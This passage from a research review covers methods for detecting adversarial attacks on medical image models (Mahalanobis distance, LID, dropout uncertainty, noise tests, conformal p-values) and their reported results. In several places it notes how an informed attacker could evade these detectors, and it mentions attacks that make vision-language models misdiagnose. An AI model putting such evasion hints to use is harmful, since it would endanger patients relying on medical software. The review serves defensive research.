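D(x) = min꜀ (f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀),

where f(x) stands for the features. A high value is suspicious. (Lee and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a high value means normal.) In the two-cluster example, if each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, the value 5 lies five standard deviations from both centres and D = 25.

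All classes share one covariance matrix. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared matrix give the same formula for class probabilities as the output layer of an ordinary neural network, so a trained network's features may already roughly have this form. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the more practical reason that most classes have too few examples to estimate a separate matrix for each. For 1,024 features, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, but a hospital may have only a few hundred images of a rare disease. But diseases can differ in how much their images vary, so a shared matrix will tend to make clean images of a highly variable disease look suspicious and adversarial images of a uniform one look too normal.

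Lee and colleagues compute the distance at several layers of the network and take a weighted sum of the results. Before scoring an image, they also shift its pixels very slightly to make it look more normal, which widened the gap between normal and abnormal inputs in their experiments. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the abnormal inputs, these two steps together raised the AUC from 0.94 to 0.99.

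However, the distance is to the nearest class, regardless of which label the model assigned. If an attack moves the features of a healthy chest X-ray into the pneumonia cluster, the distance is small and the detector does not flag the image.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two inputs can have equally dense surroundings but differently arranged neighbours. Ma and colleagues (2018) drew an example in which an adversarial point and a normal point had the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density, but only the adversarial point had neighbours spread out in many directions.

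Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures this by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by 4, or 2². Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8, or 2³. In general, if the volume grows from V₁ to V₂ as the radius grows from r₁ to r₂, the dimension is

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

LID replaces volume with the share of clean inputs that lie within the radius. If r₁, …, rₖ are the distances from x to its k nearest clean inputs, in increasing order, the estimate is

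LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹.

If an X-ray's three nearest clean neighbours are at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.693, −0.223 and 0. Their average is −0.305, so the LID is 1/0.305, or about 3.3. For a second X-ray with neighbours at 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, the logarithms are −0.105, −0.051 and 0. Their average is −0.052, so the LID is about 19.

The second X-ray has no very close neighbour, and its three neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. This is typical of spaces with many dimensions, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. The share of the volume within nine tenths of the radius falls from 73% in 3 dimensions to 14% in 19.

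A high LID suggests that an image may have been attacked. Ma and colleagues reason that clean images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images because they vary in relatively few ways. An attack can change every pixel independently, so it is likely to push the image off that surface in directions in which clean images never vary. The altered image's neighbours then tend to come from several parts of the clean data, and together they span more dimensions than any one part does.

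The LID depends only on the ratios of the distances. Neighbours at 9, 9.5 and 10 also give a LID of 19, so the score does not directly measure how far away the clean data are.

To save time, Ma and colleagues compared each image with a random batch of 100 clean images and used the 20 nearest (30 for house numbers). They computed LID at every layer and trained a logistic regression to combine the values into one score. In the network for CIFAR-10, the early layers helped little, and the difference between adversarial and clean images was largest at the output. Twenty neighbours are a fifth of the batch, so the estimate is not very local, and it is unstable with so few images. Detection improved with batches of 1,000 images.

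When detectors were trained and tested on the same attack, LID reached an AUC of 0.82 against the fast gradient attack on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 against a Carlini-Wagner-type attack, compared with 0.65 and 0.91 for kernel density. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found LID ineffective when the attacker had prepared the images on a different model. They also reported limitations when they varied the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

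### Instability under noise

PCD tests a window by measuring how strongly noise disturbs images near a decision boundary. This sensitivity to noise can also provide a score for a single image, especially if the attack stopped as soon as the label changed.

One way to create the disturbance is dropout. During training, many networks switch off a random share of their units at each step, so that no unit becomes indispensable. Developers normally keep all units on once the model is in use. Feinman and colleagues left dropout running, passed each image through the network T = 50 times and measured how much the predictions varied. For a model with one output ŷ, their uncertainty score is the ordinary variance:

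U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − [(1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ]².

If four passes give pneumonia probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98, the variance is 0.00005. If they give 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the variance is 0.09, which is suspicious. The justification, from Bayesian statistics, is that each pass acts roughly like a different network that also fits the training data, and the predictions of such networks tend to differ on inputs unlike that data.

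Feinman and colleagues compared each adversarial CIFAR-10 photograph with its original. The table shows how often density fell and uncertainty rose, the changes a detector relies on.

| Attack | Density fell | Uncertainty rose |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| BIM, stopped when the label changed | 76.4% | 83.4% |
| BIM, continued well beyond that point | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| JSMA | 91.5% | 93.5% |
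| Carlini-Wagner | 92.4% | 92.9% |

When BIM continued well past the boundary, the model usually became more certain of its wrong answer than it had been of the right one. Dropout uncertainty is then lower for the adversarial input than for the original, but density still works. A logistic regression that combined the two scores reached an overall AUC of 0.86 on these photographs and 0.93 on handwritten digits. *Adversarial Artifact Detection in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022) uses the same uncertainty score for brain signals and also warns that models can be very confident about some adversarial inputs. Computing dropout uncertainty also requires a network with dropout layers and access to those layers.

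Adding noise to the input avoids that requirement. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) uses the log-odds, the difference between a network's raw scores for two classes before they are converted to probabilities. Under noise, the log-odds of a clean image should stay fairly stable. For an adversarial image, noise partly undoes the attack and moves the log-odds back towards the true class, probably because it disrupts the attack's precise pattern across many pixels more than it disrupts the real content of the image. The detector standardises the shift in log-odds and flags the image if the shift is unusually large. The direction of the shift is also a clue to the correct label.

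Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, developed a simpler version for medical models with two classes, such as healthy and diseased. The model first computes the probability of disease for the image as it arrived. The detector then adds Gaussian noise, records how far the probability moves, repeats this eight times and takes the median. It flags the image if the change exceeds

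θ = 2 · std(t),

where t stands for the changes that the same noise causes in clean images. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.10. An X-ray whose probability of pneumonia drops from 0.95 to 0.30 is flagged, and one that drops from 0.95 to 0.92 passes.

The noise has to be strong enough to disrupt the attack but too weak to affect the diagnosis. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried strengths from 0.01 to 0.05 and found that 0.03 was the best single value across models, although the best value for individual models ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. At 0.03, a noisy clean image still had a structural similarity of 0.84 to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical. Adding the same noise to an FGSM perturbation of size 0.01 reduced its similarity to the original perturbation to 0.14. Against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label,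 a noise strength of 0.01 worked best.

The threshold of two standard deviations is based on the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie that close to the mean. The changes in clean images need not follow a normal distribution, and for some distributions as many as 25% of values lie further out. Images on which the model is undecided also change more under noise, so clean borderline cases are more likely to cause false alarms. The researchers tested only images that the model classified correctly. For their main results, they also discarded attacks that failed to change the label, so those results apply to successful attacks. The researchers expect the test to do worse against visible patches, which a little noise barely affects.

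Instead of adding random noise, a detector can look for the most damaging small change. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from any existing score g that is high for normal inputs, and replaces it with the lowest value that g takes within a small distance of the input:

g*(x) = min g(x + δ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This search tends to lower the score of a normal input only slightly and that of an abnormal input more. The method was developed for inputs from outside the training distribution in general, not specifically for attacks.

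### Diffusion-based scores

A diffusion model is a network that learns from clean images how to remove noise. For an image at any noise level, it can estimate how to change each pixel to make the image more probable. These changes form the gradient ∇ log pₜ(x), where pₜ is the distribution of clean images with noise added at level t.

Shuhai Zhang and colleagues introduced the expected perturbation score in 2023. It adds increasing amounts of noise to an image and averages these gradients over the noise levels:

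EPS(x) = Eₜ [∇ log pₜ(x)].

The result is one average per pixel. The detector compares these averages with those for clean images and treats a large difference as suspicious. Averaging over noise levels makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The score does not use the medical model, so a hospital with a diffusion model trained on the same kind of scan could apply it to a product whose internal features the hospital cannot see.

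The method is slow because the diffusion model must process each image many times. Attackers can also use image generators, and *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) points out that even well-trained detectors struggle with adversarial images produced by diffusion models and by generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. Zhou and colleagues add that attackers who know of the detector can evade it with diffusion-based attacks.

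### Training on attacks or on clean data alone

A developer can detect attacks by training a classifier to separate adversarial inputs from clean ones. Grosse and colleagues did this by adding an "adversarial" class to the model itself. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt that detector and a similar one, and trained them on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Grosse's version then caught 98.5% of new attacks of that type on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the detectors had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of adversarial ones.

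A supervised detector like this relies on future attacks resembling those in its training data. Lee and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM alone and tested them on other attacks. The table gives the AUCs for one network on CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first figure is for a detector trained on the attack being tested and the second is for one trained on FGSM.

| Scores used | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
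|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and model confidence | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.53 |
| LID | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.80 / 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis distance by class | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.87 / 0.88 |

An AUC of 0.03 is much worse than guessing and means that the detector ranked almost every BIM image as less suspicious than the clean ones. Ma and colleagues (2018) found the same with dropout uncertainty. Their detector had an AUC of 0.97 against the longer version of BIM when trained on that attack, but 0.03 when trained on the fast gradient attack. The adversarial images had clearly unusual scores in both cases, but the detector trained on the fast gradient attack had learned to associate attacks with lower model certainty, and the longer version of BIM made the model more certain. On medical images, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that detectors transferred much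 better between attacks.

A detector fitted only to clean data, such as Li and Zhu's Gaussian, needs no examples of attacks. It assumes that the fitted distribution describes clean data well and that attacks fall outside it. This avoids bias towards a particular attack, but leaves the detector without information about which departures from normal matter. For example, a scan of a rare disease may lie as far from the centre of the distribution as an attack.

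A detector's type depends on the data used to tune it as well as on its formula. Lee and colleagues used only clean images to find the centres and covariance matrix for Mahalanobis distance, but they set the layer weights with adversarial images. Ma and colleagues (2018) chose both the bandwidth for kernel density and the number of neighbours for LID by how well they detected known attacks. They also trained their detectors on images with random noise, labelled as normal, so that harmless noise would be less likely to cause an alarm. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska set the threshold for their noise test from clean images but chose the noise strength by its results on attacked ones. Such methods may perform somewhat worse than reported on attacks that their developers never tried.

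### From a score to a p-value

A kernel density of 0.10 or a LID of 19 means little by itself. What matters is how often clean inputs score as badly. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a general way to find out. The developer divides the clean data into two parts, fits the detector to one part and computes the scores of the n inputs in the other. If a high score is suspicious, the conformal p-value of a new input is

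p = (1 + number of held-out clean scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

In the earlier example, this calculation gave a p-value of 0.04 because 3 of 99 stored X-rays scored higher than the new one. When low scores are suspicious, as with kernel density, the detector instead counts the held-out scores that are at least as low as the new input's.

The method works with any score, whatever its distribution. As with the permutation test, a clean input gets a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *ConfHit* (2026), which uses conformal p-values to certify computer-generated designs, adds that the score must be trained independently of the held-out data. Otherwise the detector will fit the held-out images better than new ones, and new clean images will look too suspicious.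 Li and Zhu's threshold carries this risk because they set it on the same images they used to fit the Gaussian. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska could replace their two-standard-deviation threshold with a ranking, which would remove the need for a normal distribution.

Converting a score to a p-value changes its scale but keeps the order of the inputs. Apart from ties, the AUC stays the same, so the conversion does not help a weak score separate adversarial inputs from clean ones.

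The number of held-out scores also limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 scores, the possible values are 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. If a new X-ray scores far above every clean one, the count is 0 and p = (0 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.001. The hospital cannot tell from 999 scores whether a score that high occurs in one clean image in a thousand or one in a million. To reach 0.0001, it needs 9,999 clean scores.

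This limit matters when a hospital checks many images. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method for many simultaneous tests, controls the expected share of clean images among those flagged. To keep that share at or below 10% in a batch of 10,000 images, it flags the k images with the smallest p-values only if the largest of those p-values is at most 0.1 × k/10,000. If no p-value can be lower than 0.001, k must be at least 100, so a single attacked image could never be flagged on its own, however extreme its score. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid for conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same held-out scores.

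The false-alarm guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of held-out images, but a hospital has only one. With 99 held-out scores and a cut-off of 0.05, the long-run false-alarm rate at a particular hospital would typically be between 3% and 7%, and with 999 scores it would typically be between 4.3% and 5.7%. Bates and colleagues also constructed stricter p-values that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, are valid for the particular set a hospital has. Using them sometimes lowers the detection rate.

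Shared held-out scores cause more trouble when the p-values of many images are combined to test a whole window. If the stored scores happen to be low, the p-values of all new images will be too small together. Fisher's method in effect multiplies the p-values as if they were independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that, with large samples and three times as many new images as held-out ones, a Fisher test set to a 5% false-alarm rate would have an actual rate of 20.5% unless the user adjusted its threshold.

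## How well detection works on medical images

Several detectors that perform poorly on everyday photographs have caught nearly every attack on medical images, but none of the attackers in these experiments tried to evade the detector. The results also depend heavily on which images the researchers counted. The same method on the same collection of X-rays can have a detection rate of 99% or 86%.

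### Retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images

Ma and colleagues (2019) published what they believed was the first study of detection on medical images. They trained a ResNet-50 for each of the three tasks that Finlayson's group had used (diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma). With full access to these models, they ran FGSM, BIM, PGD and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that caps the change to each pixel. The models classified 88% to 94% of clean images correctly, but with a cap of 1/255 they were right on fewer than 0.5% of the images altered by BIM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

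The researchers then trained four detectors on one set of images and tested them on another. Both sets contained clean images and adversarial copies made with the same attack. One detector used kernel density and another used LID. The other two used the model's features directly. One was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and the other was a support vector machine that received the features rounded to coarse levels. The table gives the lowest and highest AUC over the four attacks.

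| Detector | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| LID | 0.94–1.00 | 0.78–0.97 | 0.65–0.96 |
| Features, random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Rounded features, support vector machine | 0.99–1.00 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.87–0.95 |

LID did worst against FGSM on all three kinds of image. It had beaten kernel density against FGSM on CIFAR-10 photographs, but kernel density did better on the medical images. The random forest did as well as kernel density without any special score, so the clean and adversarial features must have been easy to tell apart.

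One weakness of the near-perfect figures is that Ma's group attacked only images that the model had classified correctly, and tested the detectors on those. In use, a detector would also receive clean scans that the model misclassifies. These scans may well have unusual features and cause more false alarms.

The skin test set also had only 107 images, of which the model would have classified about 94 correctly. Even if a detector flagged none of 94 clean images, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%.

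The chest X-ray model was poor at telling collapsed lungs from healthy ones, with an AUC of only 0.61, even though its accuracy was 94%. Accuracy can be this high if collapsed lungs are rare in the data, because a model that calls every X-ray healthy is then nearly always right. A model good enough for a hospital to use may have different features, which could make adversarial inputs easier or harder to detect.

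Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on FGSM or PGD alone and tested them on the other attacks, with an AUC of 1.00 every time. But they used the same underlying images for training and testing, so the perfect scores don't show how well the detectors would work on new patients.

### Why attacks on medical images stand out

Ma and colleagues think attacks are easier to detect on medical images because the models respond to these images with simpler patterns, in which a slight distortion is easier to notice. When their network processed a photograph of an everyday object, its inner layers responded with complex shapes over a large area. Its response to a medical image was much simpler and often covered only a small region.

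They also drew heat maps of the regions that most influenced each model's answer. When an attack made a model misread a photograph of a cat, the highlighted region moved from the cat's ear to its face. On attacked medical images, it moved from the diseased area to places unrelated to the diagnosis.

This evidence is mainly pictures of a few examples. The group also plotted the features with t-SNE, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and the clean and adversarial points were almost completely separate. But t-SNE can exaggerate gaps between groups, so the AUCs are better evidence of separation than the plots.

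Li and Zhu point to the standard positioning and exposure of X-rays, which also led them to fit a single Gaussian. Clean X-rays vary less than photographs taken in different light and from different angles, so an altered X-ray is more likely to fall outside the range of clean ones.

The attacks may also run for more steps than they need. *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) argues that standard attacks push the vulnerable features of a medical image in a fixed direction, which turns them into outliers. In Ma's experiments, BIM ran for 40 steps and PGD for 20, although the models were very easy to fool. Many of those steps probably came after the label had changed and only moved the features further from normal.

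These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different consequences for detection. If attacks stand out because clean medical images are so alike, most attacks should be easy to detect. If they stand out because standard attacks go further than they need to, a more restrained attacker could be much harder to detect.

### Detectors that learn only from clean X-rays

Li and Zhu tested their Gaussian detector on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The detector was meant to protect a DenseNet-121 network that looked for 14 conditions. For each attack, the test set had 1,000 clean X-rays and 1,000 adversarial versions of them. Besides FGSM, BIM and PGD, the researchers used the momentum iterative method (MIM), in which each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones.

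In one set of experiments, the attacker had full access to the DenseNet and the cap was 0.02. In the other, the attacker knew nothing about the DenseNet and used a ResNet-50 to prepare the images, and the cap was 0.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these caps are about 5 and 13 grey levels.

Li and Zhu report F1 scores. The F1 combines the detection rate R with the precision P, which is the share of flagged images that really are adversarial:

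F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Attack | F1, full access to the model | F1, no access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| BIM | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| PGD | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| MIM | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Two standard methods for finding outliers did worse than the Gaussian in every test. An isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, scored 0.74 to 0.87. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the clean data, scored 0.75 to 0.93.

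Li and Zhu had set the threshold to flag 5% of clean images. If it did so on the test images too, the best scores mean that the detector caught practically every attack, and the score of 0.90 means that it caught about 86%. (They may in fact have reported accuracy, since they give a system with no detector a score of 0.5. On a test set that is half adversarial, the two measures give nearly the same detection rates.)

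The F1 depends on how common attacks are, even when the detector stays the same. Suppose the detector catches every attack and flags 5% of clean images. With 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 clean X-rays, it flags 1,050 images, of which 1,000 are adversarial, and the F1 is 0.98. With one adversarial X-ray among 1,000 clean ones, it flags 51 images, of which one is adversarial, and the F1 is 0.04.

BIM and PGD were the easiest attacks to detect when the attacker had full access to the model, and the hardest when the attacker had no access. Li and Zhu explain that these attacks take repeated small steps, which maximise the noise in the features of whichever model the attacker is using. When the attacker uses a substitute model, much less of that noise appears in the real model's features, which the detector measures. Some images made with a substitute may also have failed to fool the real model,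 but Li and Zhu counted them all.

How realistic a no-access attack is depends on how the attacker trained the substitute. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, point out that earlier medical studies had trained the substitute and the target on the same data. Attacks worked considerably less well when the data differed, and even less well when the network designs also differed. Training both models on everyday photographs first, as is common in medical imaging, could make attacks transfer much better. Li and Zhu do not say what data they used to train their substitute.

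The Gaussian detector also affected which clean X-rays reached the classifier. The classifier's AUC was 0.820 on the images that passed the detector, slightly higher than its 0.817 on clean images with no detector. Li and Zhu suggest that the detector wrongly rejected some clean X-rays that were hard to classify. If so, false alarms mainly affect unusual patients, who might have benefited most from the software's second opinion.

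In *Features Normalisation and Standardisation (FNS)*, Mohandas and Manwani repeated the experiment in 2023 with the same X-ray collection and network design, but rescaled the features before fitting the Gaussian. F1 scores for the four attacks rose from 88.5–92.2% to 100%. The paper describes a threshold based on 95% of clean images, as in Li and Zhu's method. But a threshold that flags 5% of clean images cannot give an F1 of 100%, even if it catches every attack. Mohandas and Manwani probably chose the threshold after seeing how the clean and adversarial scores were distributed. If so, the 100% is the best possible result rather than what a hospital could expect.

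It is also unclear why rescaling helped so much. The Mahalanobis distance already accounts for the spread of each feature, so standardising the features should hardly change it. The improvement may come from normalising each image's features, or from the small constant in the covariance matrix, which has more influence when the features are on a smaller scale.

Researchers have also extended these methods to other types of images and other scores. Dong and colleagues describe a detector for retinal cross-sections that replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of several, so clean images can form more than one cluster. They also describe a detector for X-rays based on SHAP values, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. An attack shifts the distribution of these values.

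### Smaller perturbations on cancer scans

An attacker can try to avoid detection by changing the image less. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested how much this helps on CT scans of the lungs, mammograms and MRI scans of the brain. For each kind of scan, they trained a VGG16, an older type of image network, to recognise cancer. They then trained five detectors on clean images and images altered by BIM. Two were neural networks that examined the scan itself, and the other three used features from a DenseNet.

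The table shows the detectors' accuracy on new clean images and BIM attacks. The first figure in each cell is for ε = 0.008, about two grey levels, and the second is for ε = 0.004, about one. Half of the images were adversarial, so guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 88% / 86% |
| DenseNet | 99% / 98% | 100% / 99% | 92% / 76% |
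| Logistic regression | 92% / 88% | 83% / 70% | 95% / 87% |
| Support vector machine | 91% / 87% | 81% / 69% | 84% / 81% |
| Random forest | 89% / 81% | 76% / 62% | 98% / 71% |

Halving the perturbation hardly affected the two neural networks' accuracy on CT scans and mammograms. On MRI, however, the DenseNet's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points and the random forest's by 27, which took the random forest from the best MRI detector to the worst.

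Joel's group does not report the detectors' missed attacks and false alarms separately, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them. The DenseNet's accuracy of 76% on MRI scans could mean that it passed every clean scan but caught only about half of the attacks, or that it caught every attack but flagged about half of the clean scans.

Detectors trained on small perturbations were better at finding small ones. But when the training perturbations were too small, the detectors could not learn to tell adversarial images from clean ones.

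Joel and colleagues were somewhat reassured that very small perturbations also did less damage to their models, but this may not hold for other models. At ε = 0.3/255, less than a third of the smallest size in the table, BIM and PGD reduced the accuracy of Ma's two-class chest X-ray model to 1.6% and 0.6%. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a perturbation of 1/255 reduced a retinal model's accuracy from 71% to 21% but a skin model's only from 65% to 38%. The damage an undetectable attack can do therefore varies between models.

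The file format also limits how small an attacker's changes can be. An ordinary photograph stores 256 levels of each colour, and saving it rounds away any change of less than half a level. To make smaller changes, an attacker has to use a format with finer levels, as X-rays and CT scans usually have, or alter the data after the software has opened the file.

Joel's group also compared detection with adversarial training, which teaches the medical model to classify altered images correctly. They measured overall accuracy on a test set in which half the images were adversarial, with ε = 0.004. To calculate accuracy with detection, they removed every image the ResNet detector flagged, but counted clean images flagged by mistake as errors.

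| Defence | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Detection | 76% | 76% | 74% |
| Adversarial training | 76% | 67% | 88% |
| Both | 78% | 70% | 80% |

Neither defence was consistently better, and using both helped only on CT. The comparison also somewhat favours detection, because an adversarially trained model must diagnose every image, whereas a detector can reject an attacked scan and leave it for someone else to read.

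### Testing for instability

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested their method on 5,856 chest X-rays of children, 3,200 retinal photographs and 7,023 brain MRI images. The method checks how much a little noise changes the model's answer. They used two conventional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into small patches and learns how the patches relate to one another. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool. Each cell in the next table gives the average detection rate over the four attacks, followed by the false-alarm rate.

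| Model | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| Vision transformer | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Overall, the method caught 94.8% of attacks and flagged 3.0% of clean images. It did somewhat worse on the transformer than on the other two networks. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM attacks on retinal photographs with the ResNet.

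These figures leave out failed attacks. FGSM succeeded on only 71% of images, and DeepFool on 63% with the InceptionV3 models. For the ResNet on chest X-rays, a separate analysis includes the failures, using a threshold that the researchers chose by hand. The method caught 93.8% of attacks on the 557 X-rays that the model had originally classified correctly, and 86.1% on the full test set of 624. The false-alarm rate was 3.0% in both cases.

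Whether failed attacks should count depends on what the detector is for. If it only has to prevent wrong diagnoses, missing an attack that didn't change the diagnosis does no harm. But a hospital that wants to know whether someone is tampering with its scans would also want to catch failed attempts, and this method is poorly suited to that. It checks whether the answer moves back towards the original, and a failed attack may hardly have moved the answer at all.

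The method does better on clear cases. On the 429 X-rays for which the model was most confident of the correct diagnosis before any attack, it caught 98.0% of attacks and flagged 1.8% of clean images. But this excludes almost a third of the test set. A hospital also could not select images this way, because it would need to know the correct diagnosis and how the model would have classified each image before the attack.

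The attacks may also have been easier to detect because BIM and PGD stopped as soon as the model's prediction changed, which probably left the altered images near the decision boundary. An attacker could continue altering an image until the wrong prediction was more stable.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska report that their method was more accurate than Mahalanobis distance on every model and caused fewer false alarms, but they give no figures for the comparison. They also say that an attacker could not adapt to it, because an attack that withstands noise is hard to make, but they did not test this. An informed attacker could add random noise to many copies of a scan while preparing the attack, and look for one change that fools the model on most of them.

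### Transformers, segmentation and models that read text

A vision transformer processes an image in a series of blocks. In *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification*, Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar (2022) noticed that attacks changed the features in the last blocks much more than those in the first, so they trained a small classifier on each of the first few blocks. These classifiers and the full model should roughly agree on a clean image, but when an adversarial image makes the full model give the wrong answer, the early classifiers often still give the right one.

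The detector measures disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If an early classifier gives tuberculosis a probability of 0.90 and the full model gives it 0.95, the divergence is 0.02. If the early classifier instead gives it 0.10, the divergence is 2.4. The detector combines the divergences between all pairs of classifiers into one score.

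The researchers tested this on chest X-rays for tuberculosis and retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The attacker had full access to the transformer but did not know about the extra classifiers. Among attacks that fooled the transformer, the average AUC was 0.93 for BIM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and two versions of PGD. For FGSM on retinal photographs, it was 0.76. Detection was worse at small perturbation sizes when failed attacks were included.

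The extra classifiers may be less reliable on retinal photographs. When Almalik and colleagues had five of them vote with the full model, diagnostic accuracy on clean images fell from 96% to 95% for chest X-rays and from 98% to 86% for retinal photographs. If the extra classifiers often disagree with the full model on clean images, disagreement is a weaker sign of an attack.

*Protego* (2025) detects attacks on general-purpose vision transformers from changes in the parts of an image that the model weights most, with AUCs above 0.95 for six attacks. Detectors that rely on features may still have particular difficulty with medical transformers. *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) shows that an imperceptible change can give one medical image the features of a very different one.

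Many medical models do segmentation, which means they outline organs or tumours instead of naming a disease. Attacks work on these models too. Dong and colleagues attacked a model that outlines the lungs on chest X-rays. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones, measured by the Dice coefficient (1 is perfect), fell from 0.99 to 0.35 at ε = 8/255. But only one of the eleven detection studies in their survey, which covers publications up to September 2024, dealt with segmentation.

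In *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020) cut 35 brain MRI scans into two-dimensional slices and used a Fourier transform to describe each slice by its frequencies. Smooth areas appear as low frequencies and sharp edges as high ones. In their example, an attack blurred the regular pattern and added high frequencies. Their detector is a network trained to reproduce the frequency pictures of clean slices. A new slice is suspicious if the network reproduces its frequency picture badly.

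Half of the test slices were adversarial. The best detector, a network that works on the frequencies in each image, had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99 for attacks on three segmentation models. The same type of network had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.97 when it worked on the ordinary images. The frequency detector worked only when the researchers moved the lowest frequencies to the centre of the spectrum. Without this step, the average AUC dropped from 0.98 to 0.53, barely better than guessing, even though the step only rearranges the numbers that the detector receives.

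Results for single slices don't carry over directly to whole scans. A detector that flags 3% of clean slices would flag at least one slice in 95% of clean 100-slice scans if the slices were independent. Neighbouring slices look alike, so the real figure would be lower, but a hospital would still need a threshold for the whole scan. Research on fully three-dimensional models has so far concentrated more on attacks than on detection. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024), for example, tests attacks on several network designs using four collections of CT, MRI and combined CT/PET scans.

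Vision-language models, which take both images and text, are a newer target for attacks. *When Background Matters* (2026) presents attacks that make several of these models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, give wrong diagnoses on six kinds of medical image. Some recent detectors are based on CLIP, a general model that measures how well an image matches a text. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares each image with a small set of captions and needs no access to the model under attack. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) edits CLIP itself so that part of the network responds strongly to adversarial images and weakly to clean ones. Both methods are general-purpose, and their performance on everyday images is a poor guide to their performance on X-rays, since Ma's results show that detection can differ greatly between the two.

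### Gaps in the tests

All the medical detection studies used models that the researchers had trained themselves, mostly on public image collections. None tested a detector on a commercial product in use at a hospital. The clean test images came from the same collections as the clean images used to build the detector, and no study built a detector with one hospital's scans and then counted its false alarms at another hospital or on a new scanner.

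None of these papers measured very low false-alarm rates, for which a test set of 1,000 clean images is too small. A detector can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at those rates. Suppose a detector scores one clean scan in a hundred as more suspicious than every adversarial scan and separates all the others perfectly. Its AUC is 0.99, but a hospital using it can't catch any attacks without flagging at least 1% of its clean scans.

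The attacks were also very similar, and nearly all of them used the model's gradient to make small changes to the pixels. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) notes that attacks made directly on the image dominate chest X-ray research in general, and examines whether a model can be made to fail on an image that is still a plausible X-ray. The detection studies did not test attacks that aim to produce plausible X-rays, nor did they test visible patches or rotated images.

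Finally, every detector tested scans one at a time. None of these studies used the window tests that detected small attacks in groups of photographs.

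## How well detection works on physiological signals and patient records

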